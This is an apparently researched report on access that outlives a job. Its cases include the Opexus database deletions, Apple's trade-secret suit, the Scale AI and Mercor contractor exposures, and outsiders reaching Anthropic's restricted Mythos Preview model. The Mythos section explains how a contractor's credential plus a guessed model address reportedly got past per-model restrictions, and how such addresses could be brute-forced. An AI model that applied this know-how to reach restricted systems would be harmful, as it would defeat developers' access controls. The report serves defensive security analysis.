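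The engineer denies wrongdoing through his lawyer, and his new employer said a two-day internal investigation found the claims unsubstantiated. An agency official told reporters that he had returned his laptop and lost his credentials when he left, according to TechSpot. The agency's inspector general opened an investigation into the complaint, Newsday reported, but no result appears to be public. The official's account, if correct, rebuts the claim about credentials but not the one about the thumb drive, because returning a laptop would not delete any copied data.

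### No documented case involving AI access

There is no documented public case of a seconded worker who kept access to an AI system after the assignment ended. Elez's case comes closest, but nobody has established that his xAI key came from a job he had already left. The findings about DOGE accounts all concern government data.

This is weak evidence that such cases are rare. The two GAO audits followed the accounts of only three people, but GAO counted at least 128 DOGE staff who had left their posts in the Executive Office of the President by the end of January 2026. The audits were also limited to payment and personnel systems and did not look at AI tools. An auditor who checks whether a departed worker's logins are closed could easily miss an API key in a script, especially if a company outside the government issued it.

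## Two departures in which access reportedly stayed open: Opexus and Apple

Opexus, a company that runs software for US federal agencies, fired twin brothers in February 2025 and cut off only one brother's access in time. Apple alleges that an engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026 kept a work laptop and continued to access Apple's files. Neither case concerns access to an AI model, but court documents in both describe step by step how access continued after the job ended, and no known public case about an AI model has a comparable record.

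The people in both cases were regular employees, not temporary access holders, although the agencies whose data the brothers handled would have seen them as a contractor's staff. Closing a regular employee's accounts is much the same task as closing a temporary worker's. The Opexus evidence is far stronger because one brother pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other, while no court has tested Apple's claims.

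### Opexus cut off one brother and missed the other

The court documents refer only to "Company-1", which Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identified as Opexus. Opexus served more than 45 federal agencies and kept some of their data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia. It hired Muneeb Akhter in October 2023 and his brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into a government computer, among other crimes, and had gone to prison.

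Opexus dismissed the brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after discovering Sohaib's conviction, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Prosecutors set out the following hours in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). All times are approximate:

- **4:50 p.m.** Opexus fires both brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and his virtual private network (VPN) connection, which let him reach the company's internal network from home.
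- **4:55 p.m.** Sohaib tries to get into the network and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected.
- **4:56 p.m.** Muneeb stops other users from connecting to an agency's database or changing it, then deletes it.
- **4:58 p.m.** He deletes a database that the Department of Homeland Security was using.
- **5:52 p.m.** By now he has deleted about 96 databases, many of them holding freedom-of-information records or investigative files.
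- **6:22 to 6:28 p.m.** He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive.

Muneeb also asked an AI tool that evening about clearing system logs. The times in the indictment imply that he deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. The Justice Department's later press release says the deletions took place over "several hours", but the indictment is probably more reliable here because it gives clock times.

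Some of the evidence came from the company's recording of the dismissal call, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. The human resources representative left within two minutes of firing the brothers, who stayed on without realising that they were still being recorded. The recording captured Sohaib asking whether his brother was still on the VPN.

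Opexus knew how to cut someone off, since Sohaib's access had ended by the time he tried to use it. It has not publicly explained why Muneeb's access stayed open. Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, wrote that the company simply forgot about him. One possible reason is that Sohaib's conviction had prompted the dismissals, so staff may have prepared the paperwork for him and added his brother late, but this is a guess.

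It is also unclear whether Muneeb logged in again or was still using a connection he had opened before the meeting. Disabling an account stops new logins, but on many systems an open connection keeps working until it times out or an administrator ends it. Access stayed open for at least 62 minutes, from the dismissal to the last deletion, and nobody has published when Opexus closed it.

Opexus acknowledged in December 2025 that it had handled the terminations badly. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, it retrained its human resources staff to follow its standard procedures, which suggests that suitable procedures already existed on 18 February and someone skipped a step. It also extended its background checks from seven years to ten. A seven-year check in October 2023 would have reached back only to October 2016, a year after the brothers'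 sentencing, so a ten-year check would probably have caught them, but it would not close an account left open after a dismissal.

Backups limited the damage. On the recording, Muneeb expected the company to recover the databases from daily copies, and Opexus told CyberScoop that it had helped customers restore data. But The Record reported that one agency lost records of information requests from 18 February to 18 March. Senator Bill Cassidy wrote to Opexus in early 2026 to ask why it had not ended the brothers' access immediately and whether it had recovered the databases. The Senate HELP Committee published his letter in *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*.

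### The plea, the verdict and the sentences still to come

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He has since tried to withdraw the plea in handwritten letters from prison, Sims reported.

Sohaib nearly pleaded guilty on the same day. He had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still allowed prosecutors to use an edited version of the signed statement at his trial, because he had accepted this in the plea agreement. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms.

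Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison. The court had planned to sentence him on 9 September 2026, but no sentence appears to be public. The Justice Department's case page, updated in July, lists only one upcoming sentencing hearing, on 16 December, without naming the brother, so Sohaib's hearing may have moved to that date.

### What closing Muneeb's account would not have stopped

If Opexus had disabled Muneeb's account and ended his connection at 4:50 p.m., he could not have deleted the databases, but several other parts of the case would still have happened.

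The password trafficking took place on 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal. Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had complained to the EEOC through a website that Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Opexus could have prevented this misuse of valid access by storing passwords in a form that staff could not read.

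Prosecutors wrote that Muneeb also took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. He tried them on other websites, where many people had reused the same password, and logged into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. One wire fraud count concerns an airline ticket booked with a victim's miles on 1 December 2025, more than nine months after Opexus fired him. The company could not revoke these logins by closing his account, because they belonged to other people. Each victim had to learn of the theft and then change the reused password on every site.

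The brothers also still had their company laptops, because Opexus fired them by video call and nobody was in the room to collect the equipment. Muneeb copied the EEOC files at 6:22 p.m. from the laptop itself, so he may not have needed the network by then. On 21 February someone working with the brothers reinstalled the operating system on both laptops, which removed evidence. The Record reported that the brothers returned the laptops only after this.

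Government agencies, as well as Opexus, had equipment to recover. Two days after the dismissal, Muneeb tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by the Department of Homeland Security. When he drove to Texas on 24 February, he took an identity card issued by a government agency. Prosecutors do not say how he obtained either item. A supplier's customers, like the agencies that borrowed staff from one another, may issue equipment that the supplier doesn't know to ask for.

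### Apple's allegations against a former engineer

Apple sued on 10 July 2026 in a federal court in California. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) lists the individual defendants as Chang Liu, an engineer, and Tang Yew Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple accuses OpenAI of a scheme to obtain secrets through former employees, job interviews and suppliers, but only the allegations about Liu concern access that continued after a job ended.

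Liu left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years at the company. Apple says that it asked him to sign a reminder of his duty of confidentiality, according to a paragraph of the complaint quoted in the online discussion *Apple v. OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported Apple's claims that he failed to return at least one work laptop, did not confirm that he had returned his devices, and did not reply to requests for an exit interview. The Treasury, by contrast, forgot to hold an exit interview with its departing worker.

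In the complaint, Apple (2026) alleges that the laptop was still authenticated to its network, meaning that Apple's systems still recognized it as an approved machine. Liu then allegedly exploited "a rare, previously unknown" authentication bug to open shared network folders. Apple claims that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including information about unreleased products, while developing hardware for OpenAI. It also alleges that he neither reported the bug nor deleted the program that gave him access.

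The most quoted evidence is a message Liu allegedly sent to Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a former colleague who still worked at Apple: "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." If the message is genuine, it suggests he had not expected access, but it does not establish what he did with it.

Apple alleges that Peng also used her own laptop to help Liu get information, according to Fortune (2026). If so, closing Liu's access during offboarding would have ended only one of two routes to the files, because the other depended on a current employee misusing her valid access.

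Apple came across the bug while investigating internal messages, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). By Apple's account, then, its routine checks on departing staff did not reveal that a former employee was still reading its files.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI disputes Apple's account. In a public response, it wrote that Apple employees had contacted Liu after he left and asked for his help finding the information, and that Apple had only recently admitted this. OpenAI also published messages that it believes support its version. Liu does not appear to have replied separately.

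OpenAI also blamed Apple for the access itself. It said that residual access was a common issue at Apple because the company managed system access poorly when people left, and that former employees may still have access to Apple's files without wanting it or knowing about it.

Both companies have an interest in how the court sees the alleged bug, because US trade secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Apple could more easily show reasonable care if the bug was rare and unknown than if the company habitually left accounts open. Apple's investigators presumably know how the bug worked and how many other former employees it affected, and that evidence would be more persuasive than either company's description.

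Both accounts of Liu's conduct could be partly true. A former colleague may have asked him to find a file, and he may then have looked at others. OpenAI's version would explain why he opened Apple's folders after he left, but would not easily explain dozens of downloads over several weeks, if Apple can prove them. A request from a colleague is also not necessarily permission from Apple.

In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had never properly identified the trade secrets. It also said it had no interest in Apple's confidential material because it was building something entirely different. Apple filed a 32-page opposition on 19 August that restated its main allegations against Liu and Tan, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). The court had not ruled on the motion by then.

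### An overlooked account and an alleged login flaw

Opexus could have avoided the deletions with an ordinary checklist. Someone needed to confirm, before the meeting began, that both people had lost access. An hour later would have been too late, because Muneeb had finished deleting databases by then.

Apple's version describes a failure that a checklist might miss. Many systems keep an authentication token on a person's device after they log in. The server should reject that token once the person's account closes, but a programming mistake can let it through. An administrator would then see a closed account while the person's old laptop could still get in. Apple's bug may have been different, but any flaw in the server's check would have a similar effect.

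If OpenAI's account is right, however, the two cases are much more alike. Apple would have failed to close access it knew how to close, and the main difference from Opexus would be that the access stayed open for weeks.

An unreturned laptop makes either failure worse, because it can hold copied files and a working login. Getting it back promptly removes the login and preserves evidence of what the person did, although they may already have copied the files elsewhere. An employer shouldn't wait for the laptop before revoking access, since a departing worker can ignore a request to return it, as Apple says Liu did. The employer can usually lock or erase a managed laptop remotely, but only if the laptop connects to the internet, and erasing it would also destroy evidence.

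Employers can set an alert for any successful login or request by someone whose employment has ended. This would help whether access stayed open because of an overlooked account or a bug. At Opexus, an alert would not have saved the first few databases. But if the deletions were evenly spaced and someone had stopped Muneeb ten minutes after he began, he would have destroyed about 17 databases instead of 96.

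### How far the lessons carry over to AI access

The Opexus lesson applies almost unchanged to chat accounts that an employer manages. An administrator has to remove every departing person's access by the time that person hears of the dismissal, and end any sessions still open in a browser or app. If staff reach the chatbot through the employer's main login, disabling that login may do most of this at once.

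API keys are harder to shut off because an administrator has to revoke them separately. Opexus stopped Sohaib by disabling his VPN connection and Windows account, which he needed to reach the company's servers, but neither step would have disabled an API key. At one request per second, a key left active for 62 minutes would allow 3,720 requests.

Shared keys pose a problem similar to that of the 5,400 stolen logins. A contractor may have copied a colleague's key, or one that the whole project uses, and closing the contractor's own account disables neither. The developer or its customer has to replace every key the contractor could read, which is tedious but much easier than persuading thousands of strangers to change their passwords. An alert for former workers' names would also miss the use of a shared key, because the requests would not carry the contractor's name.

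Device return matters less for a hosted model than it did in these cases, provided that the developer's server checks each request properly, because the developer can cancel a tester's credentials while the laptop is still in the tester's home. But a login flaw like the one Apple describes would undermine this advantage, and a customer that had correctly removed a worker could not fix a flaw in the developer's system. If the flaw affected only devices that had logged in earlier, an administrator who tested the old account from a new computer would be refused and could wrongly conclude that access had ended.

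The laptop matters more if it holds transcripts, internal documents or downloaded weights, but getting it back helps only if the tester hasn't copied them elsewhere.

The harm would also be harder to notice and to undo. Opexus's customers could hardly overlook missing databases, and the company could restore data from backups. A former tester who used an unreleased model would leave nothing missing, and backups could not undo what the tester had learned or produced. Apple's allegations are closer to the AI problem in this respect, because a person can copy files for weeks without disturbing anyone who uses them. But a departed worker who can still instruct an AI agent with permission to change its host's databases could cause the same kind of damage as Muneeb did. The host would then have to cut off the agent's access to the databases as well as the worker's access to the agent.

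## Contractors who train and rate models: Scale AI and Mercor

Opexus missed one of the two people whose access it had to remove, and companies that supply contractors to train AI models may have to remove access for hundreds in a day. Two of these suppliers have exposed material about their clients' projects. Reporters discovered in 2025 that Scale AI had left documents open to anyone with a link, and hackers broke into Mercor in 2026. There is no sign that a departed contractor caused either exposure, but both show that suppliers hold a lot of material that closing a worker's account does not protect.

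### How the work is organised

A developer tells the supplier what it wants its model to do better, and the supplier recruits people, pays them and gives them most of their tools. Katya, a writer who asked for a pseudonym, described her work for Mercor in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. It added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

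The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the channel that it was over. Within days Mercor offered her another project, rating conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed. Mercor says about 30,000 people work through it each week, according to 凤凰网.

Contractors are also dismissed individually. The OpenAI-related projects that Cox described, some with more than ten thousand contractors, forbid workers to use AI for their tasks. One contractor told him that people "are let go for it all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. That is one person's impression, but two of Cox's sources knew of such removals.

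Mercor's *Getting Started* lists several kinds of access for new workers: an onboarding document with instructions and contacts, a Slack channel, shared files in Google Drive, Airtable or Notion, and any API key or product login the project needs. Some projects also use separate rating tools, in which workers compare or score a model's answers. Ending one person's access may therefore require action by the supplier, the company that runs the rating tool and the developer.

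### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarised the findings. Business Insider's reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. Some were labelled "confidential", and some let anyone with the link edit them.

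The Google files included at least seven confidential manuals that described weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale had tried to disguise its clients' identities, but some files still showed Google's branding. The Meta files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech. The xAI files described at least ten projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics.

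Scale had also exposed information about its own workers. Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks".

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled users' ability to share documents publicly from the systems it managed. It did not mention copies that outsiders might already have made.

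It is hard to tell whether Scale lost any clients because of the exposure. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the company a few weeks earlier, which gave Meta's competitors a separate reason to leave. Ticong relayed a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were pulling back, but OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months.

### Why closing an account does not close a link

The owner of a Google Docs file can share it with particular accounts or with anyone who has the link. Google checks the identity of anyone opening a file shared with particular accounts, so closing a worker's account or taking it off the list ends that worker's access. Google doesn't do this check when the file is shared by link, so the link itself works as the credential, much as an API key does.

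A contractor whom Scale removed for cheating could therefore have opened the manual from their browser history months later. If the file was editable, they could also have changed the instructions that current workers were following. Everyone used the same link, so Scale could not have revoked it for just one person. It would have had to restrict the file and then give access back to each current worker.

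Open links are tempting because a manager can share a document with a channel of 500 people at once, without collecting 500 email addresses. Supplier-managed accounts are a safer way to do this. According to Mercor's *Expert Email*, everyone on an active project has had a Google account run by Mercor since February 2026. A manager can limit a file to those accounts, and closing a worker's account then ends that worker's access to every file shared this way. But the accounts don't protect files left open to the public.

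### How hackers got into Mercor

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs connect to many companies' AI models. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. On 19 March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, which probably helped them take over a LiteLLM maintainer's account. On 24 March they used that account to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

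The added code searched each computer for passwords, keys and cloud login details, and sent them to the attackers. In one version, it ran whenever the programming language Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

The malicious versions disappeared within hours of their discovery, but according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder could reach some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. Stolen credentials would explain the continued access, because they keep working after the malicious program is gone. Mercor wrote that it had detected and blocked the intruder quickly, although six days would have given the intruder ample time to copy files.

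### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information about some of its workers. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports Mercor's statement that the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The company said it had seen no fraudulent use of that information, and that the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

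Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed to have taken far more. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported a claim of about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Smalley wrote in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had four terabytes. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP. The researchers believe the two groups had recently begun to work together.

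Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Teiss reported that Meta later ended the relationship.

Workers sued Mercor, which faced at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

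The allegation about screenshots matters to developers too. Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* explains that the monitoring software takes a few screenshots an hour while a worker's timer is running. This helps Mercor catch people who share accounts or use forbidden tools. But screenshots taken during work on a client's project also show the project, so the monitoring creates another set of confidential records that a hacker could steal.

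Offboarding would not have reduced these records. Nearly five million people are registered with Mercor, but only about 30,000 work for it in a given week, which leaves more than 99% inactive. Many may never have worked on a project, but Mercor can remove the logins of those who have and still hold their interview recordings. A supplier could limit the damage from a breach by deleting old recordings and screenshots on a schedule, whether or not anyone has left.

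### What a supplier's records reveal about a developer

A supplier needs to know the names its clients use for projects and systems. Its chat channels contain project names, its instructions contain the addresses of test systems, and its support tickets record what workers could not open. Suppose a stolen ticket reads "cannot log in to cedar-eval-3". A reader could guess that the developer names its test models after trees and numbers them, and that "cedar-eval-4" may exist. The guess alone should not give access, because the server should still require a credential. But somebody who already has a working credential would know which names to try. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) asserts that outsiders used Anthropic's naming conventions from the Mercor data in this way to reach the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview.

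A developer can do much less about stolen instructions than about stolen names, which it can make useless by choosing new ones. The Bard manuals would have shown a competitor where Google's chatbot was weak, and a list of grading criteria shows what a developer considers a good answer.

The data may also be valuable in itself. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy of the Mercor data, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A buyer might therefore have got months of expert work for less than Mercor pays for one day of it. This depends on how much finished training data the hackers had, which he acknowledges nobody outside knows.

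Departing contractors remember some of the same information. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* forbids them to discuss clients, share screenshots or reuse their work elsewhere. Katya did not know whose model she was training, which protected the client's name more reliably than such a rule because she could not reveal it. It was also harder on her, since she could not judge whether she wanted to help that company.

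### Why turnover matters

A small calculation shows how turnover multiplies rare mistakes. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any supplier. Suppose that a project has 10,000 workers, that 5% of them leave each week and the supplier replaces them, and that it fails to close the accounts of 1% of those who leave:

- 10,000 × 5% = 500 departures a week
- 500 × 1% = 5 missed accounts a week
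- 5 × 52 = 260 missed accounts a year

A permanent workforce of the same size that lost 15% of its people a year would have 1,500 departures and, at the same error rate, 15 missed accounts. The contractor project has about 17 times as many missed accounts because more people leave it.

More leavers keep access when each worker has separate accounts. If each worker has four credentials and the supplier independently fails to revoke each one 1% of the time, about 4% of leavers keep at least one, or roughly 20 people a week instead of five.

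If the supplier checks all open accounts against its list of current workers every four weeks and closes the extras, the original five missed accounts a week never build up beyond 20. A missed account then stays open for an average of about two weeks after the worker leaves.

Cancelling a project removes everyone on it at once, so departures are not independent. The supplier can shut the channel and all its folders in one step, which is easier than finding 500 people individually. But if someone forgets that step, all 500 keep their access.

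### What suppliers promise about ending access

Suppliers publish rules on ending access, but these are vague about timing. In *Project Offboarding*, Mercor promises to revoke access to tools such as Slack and Airtable "shortly" after a project ends. Turing, another supplier of AI training work, uses the same word for Slack and company email in its own *Project Offboarding*. Neither page sets a deadline in hours or days.

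According to Mercor's *Okta Access*, however, the company revokes a worker's central login, which runs on a service called Okta, only when all of the worker's contracts have ended. This is reasonable, because someone with a second project still needs to log in, but Mercor then has to remove access to the first project's channels and files separately and could miss some. The central login also does not cover some rating tools, such as Feather and SuperAnnotate, which have their own access methods, so disabling it may leave a worker's access to those tools intact.

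Mercor tells workers on a paused project that they remain in its pool and should keep watching Slack for updates. It deliberately keeps their Slack access open, but if the project never resumes, there may be no obvious day when that access should have ended.

The *Information Security Terms & Conditions* of iMerit, a data-labelling company, require consultants to return or securely destroy confidential information when each piece of work is complete. An older version of Mercor's *Terms of service* barred workers for two years from working for clients they had met through Mercor, unless Mercor agreed. The clause resembled a cooling-off period, but it concerned Mercor's business relationships, and a worker could obey it while still holding a client's files.

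Turing advises people whose project has ended but who cannot apply for a new one to check whether their old Slack access still works and, if it does, to ask Turing's staff to finish the offboarding. Presumably some accounts do stay open, though Turing does not say how many or for how long. People who want another project have a reason to report an open account, because it is holding them up, but a worker whom Turing has banned for cheating has no such reason.

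## Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's access shared with outsiders

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because attackers could use these abilities and the company wanted to give defenders a head start.

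A handful of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the access of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models, along with details exposed in the Mercor breach. The contractor was reportedly still under contract at the time, so the access was valid but misused, and faster offboarding would not have prevented the incident.

### How the group reportedly got in

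Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited documents and one unnamed person who feared reprisals. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces some of the most detailed passages. They give this sequence:

- Members of a private channel on the chat platform Discord hunt for information about unreleased AI models. They use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left unprotected.
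- One member has permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, through a company for which the member has done contract work. Bloomberg did not name the company, for security reasons.
- In March, the Mercor breach reveals the format that Anthropic uses for its models' online locations.
- On 7 April, Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations for defensive security work. The group guesses the model's location from the format and starts using it that day.
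- For the next two weeks the group uses the model regularly, for tasks such as building simple websites.
- On 21 April, Bloomberg publishes its report, and Anthropic confirms that it is investigating.

Bloomberg's unnamed source was apparently the contractor. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says the group relied on access the source had through work for an Anthropic contractor. The source would know how the group got in, but would also have good reason to make the episode sound harmless.

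The evidence that the group had access is fairly strong. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account. But a demonstration proves only that the access worked at that moment. It is weaker evidence of when the access began, and it provides almost no evidence of what the group did in between.

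The source also claimed that the group could reach "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models. The contractor may have had permission to test several of them, but sharing them with the group would still have been misuse.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

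In its statement, Anthropic did not confirm the guess, the contractor's role or the start date. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that Anthropic also had not confirmed how broad the access was or how long it lasted. Anthropic made the statement at the start of its investigation, when it could not yet have ruled out much.

### What later articles added

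Most later articles retold Bloomberg's report, and some introduced discrepancies. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* gives the launch date as 10 April. In *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Jungco (2026) wrote that the group got in "just days after" the limited release, but also relayed The Guardian's account that it happened on the same day. In *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, Doyle (2026) wrote that the group had tried many times since the model's debut, and then that it got in on the day of the announcement.

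The best-supported date for both the announcement and the first access is 7 April. Bloomberg reported that the two happened on the same day, and The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* dates the announcement to 7 April. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg that date.

A more consequential claim is that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* attributes this to Bloomberg's report and says the accounts belonged to vendors that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses. Neither Slashdot's extract from Bloomberg's report nor the shorter one in *Tymoteusz's Shortform* mentions shared accounts or keys. Both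 describe one person with permission to evaluate models. The claim could come from another part of Bloomberg's article, but it should not count as an established part of the incident without better evidence.

Tom's Hardware reported in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* that the worker opened the model to "colleagues". Bloomberg described them as fellow members of a Discord channel, and there is no sign that they worked together. Tom's Hardware also wrote that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", which overstates Mercor's role. The group used the stolen data to work out where to look, but the contractor's access let them in. Nobody has established that the contractor worked through Mercor.

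### Why this was probably not residual access

The Next Web and Hackread describe the contractor as "currently employed" at a company working with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also uses the present tense. All three relied on Bloomberg's article, so their descriptions are interpretations of it and not independent evidence.

Bloomberg's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the person was still a contractor. In the extracts, the person "has permission" to use Anthropic's models and got it from a company for which they "have performed contract work". The second phrase could describe a finished job. If it does, and the company had forgotten to withdraw the permission, this would be residual access. The more natural reading is that the person was still engaged, since Bloomberg described the permission as current and did not mention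 that the work had ended.

Two other accounts suggest leftover access more directly. Breached.Company wrote that the contractor's credentials "still functioned" and that somebody should have replaced them after the Mercor breach. Infinum's *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached* describes the credentials as "still active", but that phrase is weak evidence of leftover access because it also fits a current worker's credentials.

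Neither account appears to have its own source. Infinum's is a company blog post. Breached.Company's explains a viral tweet using press reports, and its dates are unreliable. It gives the wrong launch date, and it puts the time between the disclosure of the Mercor breach and the group's access at ten days in one passage and at least 30 days in another. The gap was seven days, counting from the article's own date for Mercor's confirmation, 31 March.

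Replacing the credentials probably would not have helped, because the company would have issued the new ones to the same contractor, who could have shared them too.

### The check that the vendor environment seems to have lacked

A vendor environment is a system, run by or for a supplier, that the supplier's workers use to access a developer's models. It means the developer does not have to manage every outside worker itself, and it lets the supplier add its own instructions and rating tools.

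In one common arrangement, a worker signs in to the supplier's system and types a prompt. The system forwards the prompt to the developer with the supplier's own credential and the name of the requested model. The developer can tell which supplier sent the request, but not necessarily which worker.

Anthropic has not explained how this vendor's environment worked, but two commentators inferred the same flaw from public reports. Kyars (2026), in a reconstruction on his personal blog, concluded that the environment accepted the guessed location because the contractor already had legitimate access there. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name".

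If they are right, the missing control was separate permission for each model. Suppose a contractor assigned to test models A and B guesses the name of model C and sends it a request. A server that checks only whether the contractor's credential is valid will pass the request to C, but one that also checks which models the credential may use will reject it.

New models should be closed to everyone until somebody grants permission. If a model is open to all evaluators until an administrator restricts it, anyone who guesses its name before then can use it. The Mythos group reportedly gained access in less than a day.

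Anthropic seems to have had a check of this kind on its main service. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic's Most Dangerous Model Was Accessed Without Authorization on Day One* (2026), standard API accounts could not see or use Mythos Preview's identifier. The Next Web blamed a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor.

Anthropic could probably have closed that gap itself by restricting the vendor's credential to a list of models that excluded Mythos. This would have protected the model even if the vendor checked nothing. But if only some of the vendor's workers needed Mythos, the vendor would have had to check each worker's permissions or pass each worker's identity to Anthropic so that Anthropic could check them.

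Separate permissions for each worker and model take work to maintain. A vendor with 500 workers and 20 models would have 10,000 to manage, so an administrator may prefer a single group that can use every model. A reasonable compromise is to give workers access by project. A worker on a project that tests two models gets access to those two and loses it on leaving the project, even if the worker's main login stays open for other work.

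### Why a hidden address is no protection

A model's online address tells a computer where to send requests. It is a poor substitute for a password because it isn't meant to be secret. It may appear in instructions, program code, error messages and browser histories, and every legitimate user of the model needs it. As with Scale AI's open links, the developer also can't withdraw it from just one person.

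The group did not have to guess much. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published the model's name and that a security lapse had revealed its existence even earlier. The group still needed only the format, which the Mercor data reportedly supplied.

Even without the Mercor data, an outsider might have guessed the address. If it had three uncertain parts, such as the order of the words, the version label and the date, with five plausible options for each, there would be 125 possible addresses. A script sending one request a second could try them all in about two minutes. By contrast, guessing a random 128-bit key at a billion tries a second would take more than a billion trillion years on average.

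Anthropic could have given the model a long random address that nobody could guess, but the address would still leak if someone left it in public code. Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think* reports that in May a website that tracks AI products spotted references to "claude-mythos-1-preview" in Anthropic's source code. Those references did not let readers use the model, and such a leak would not matter if every route to the model checked permissions properly.

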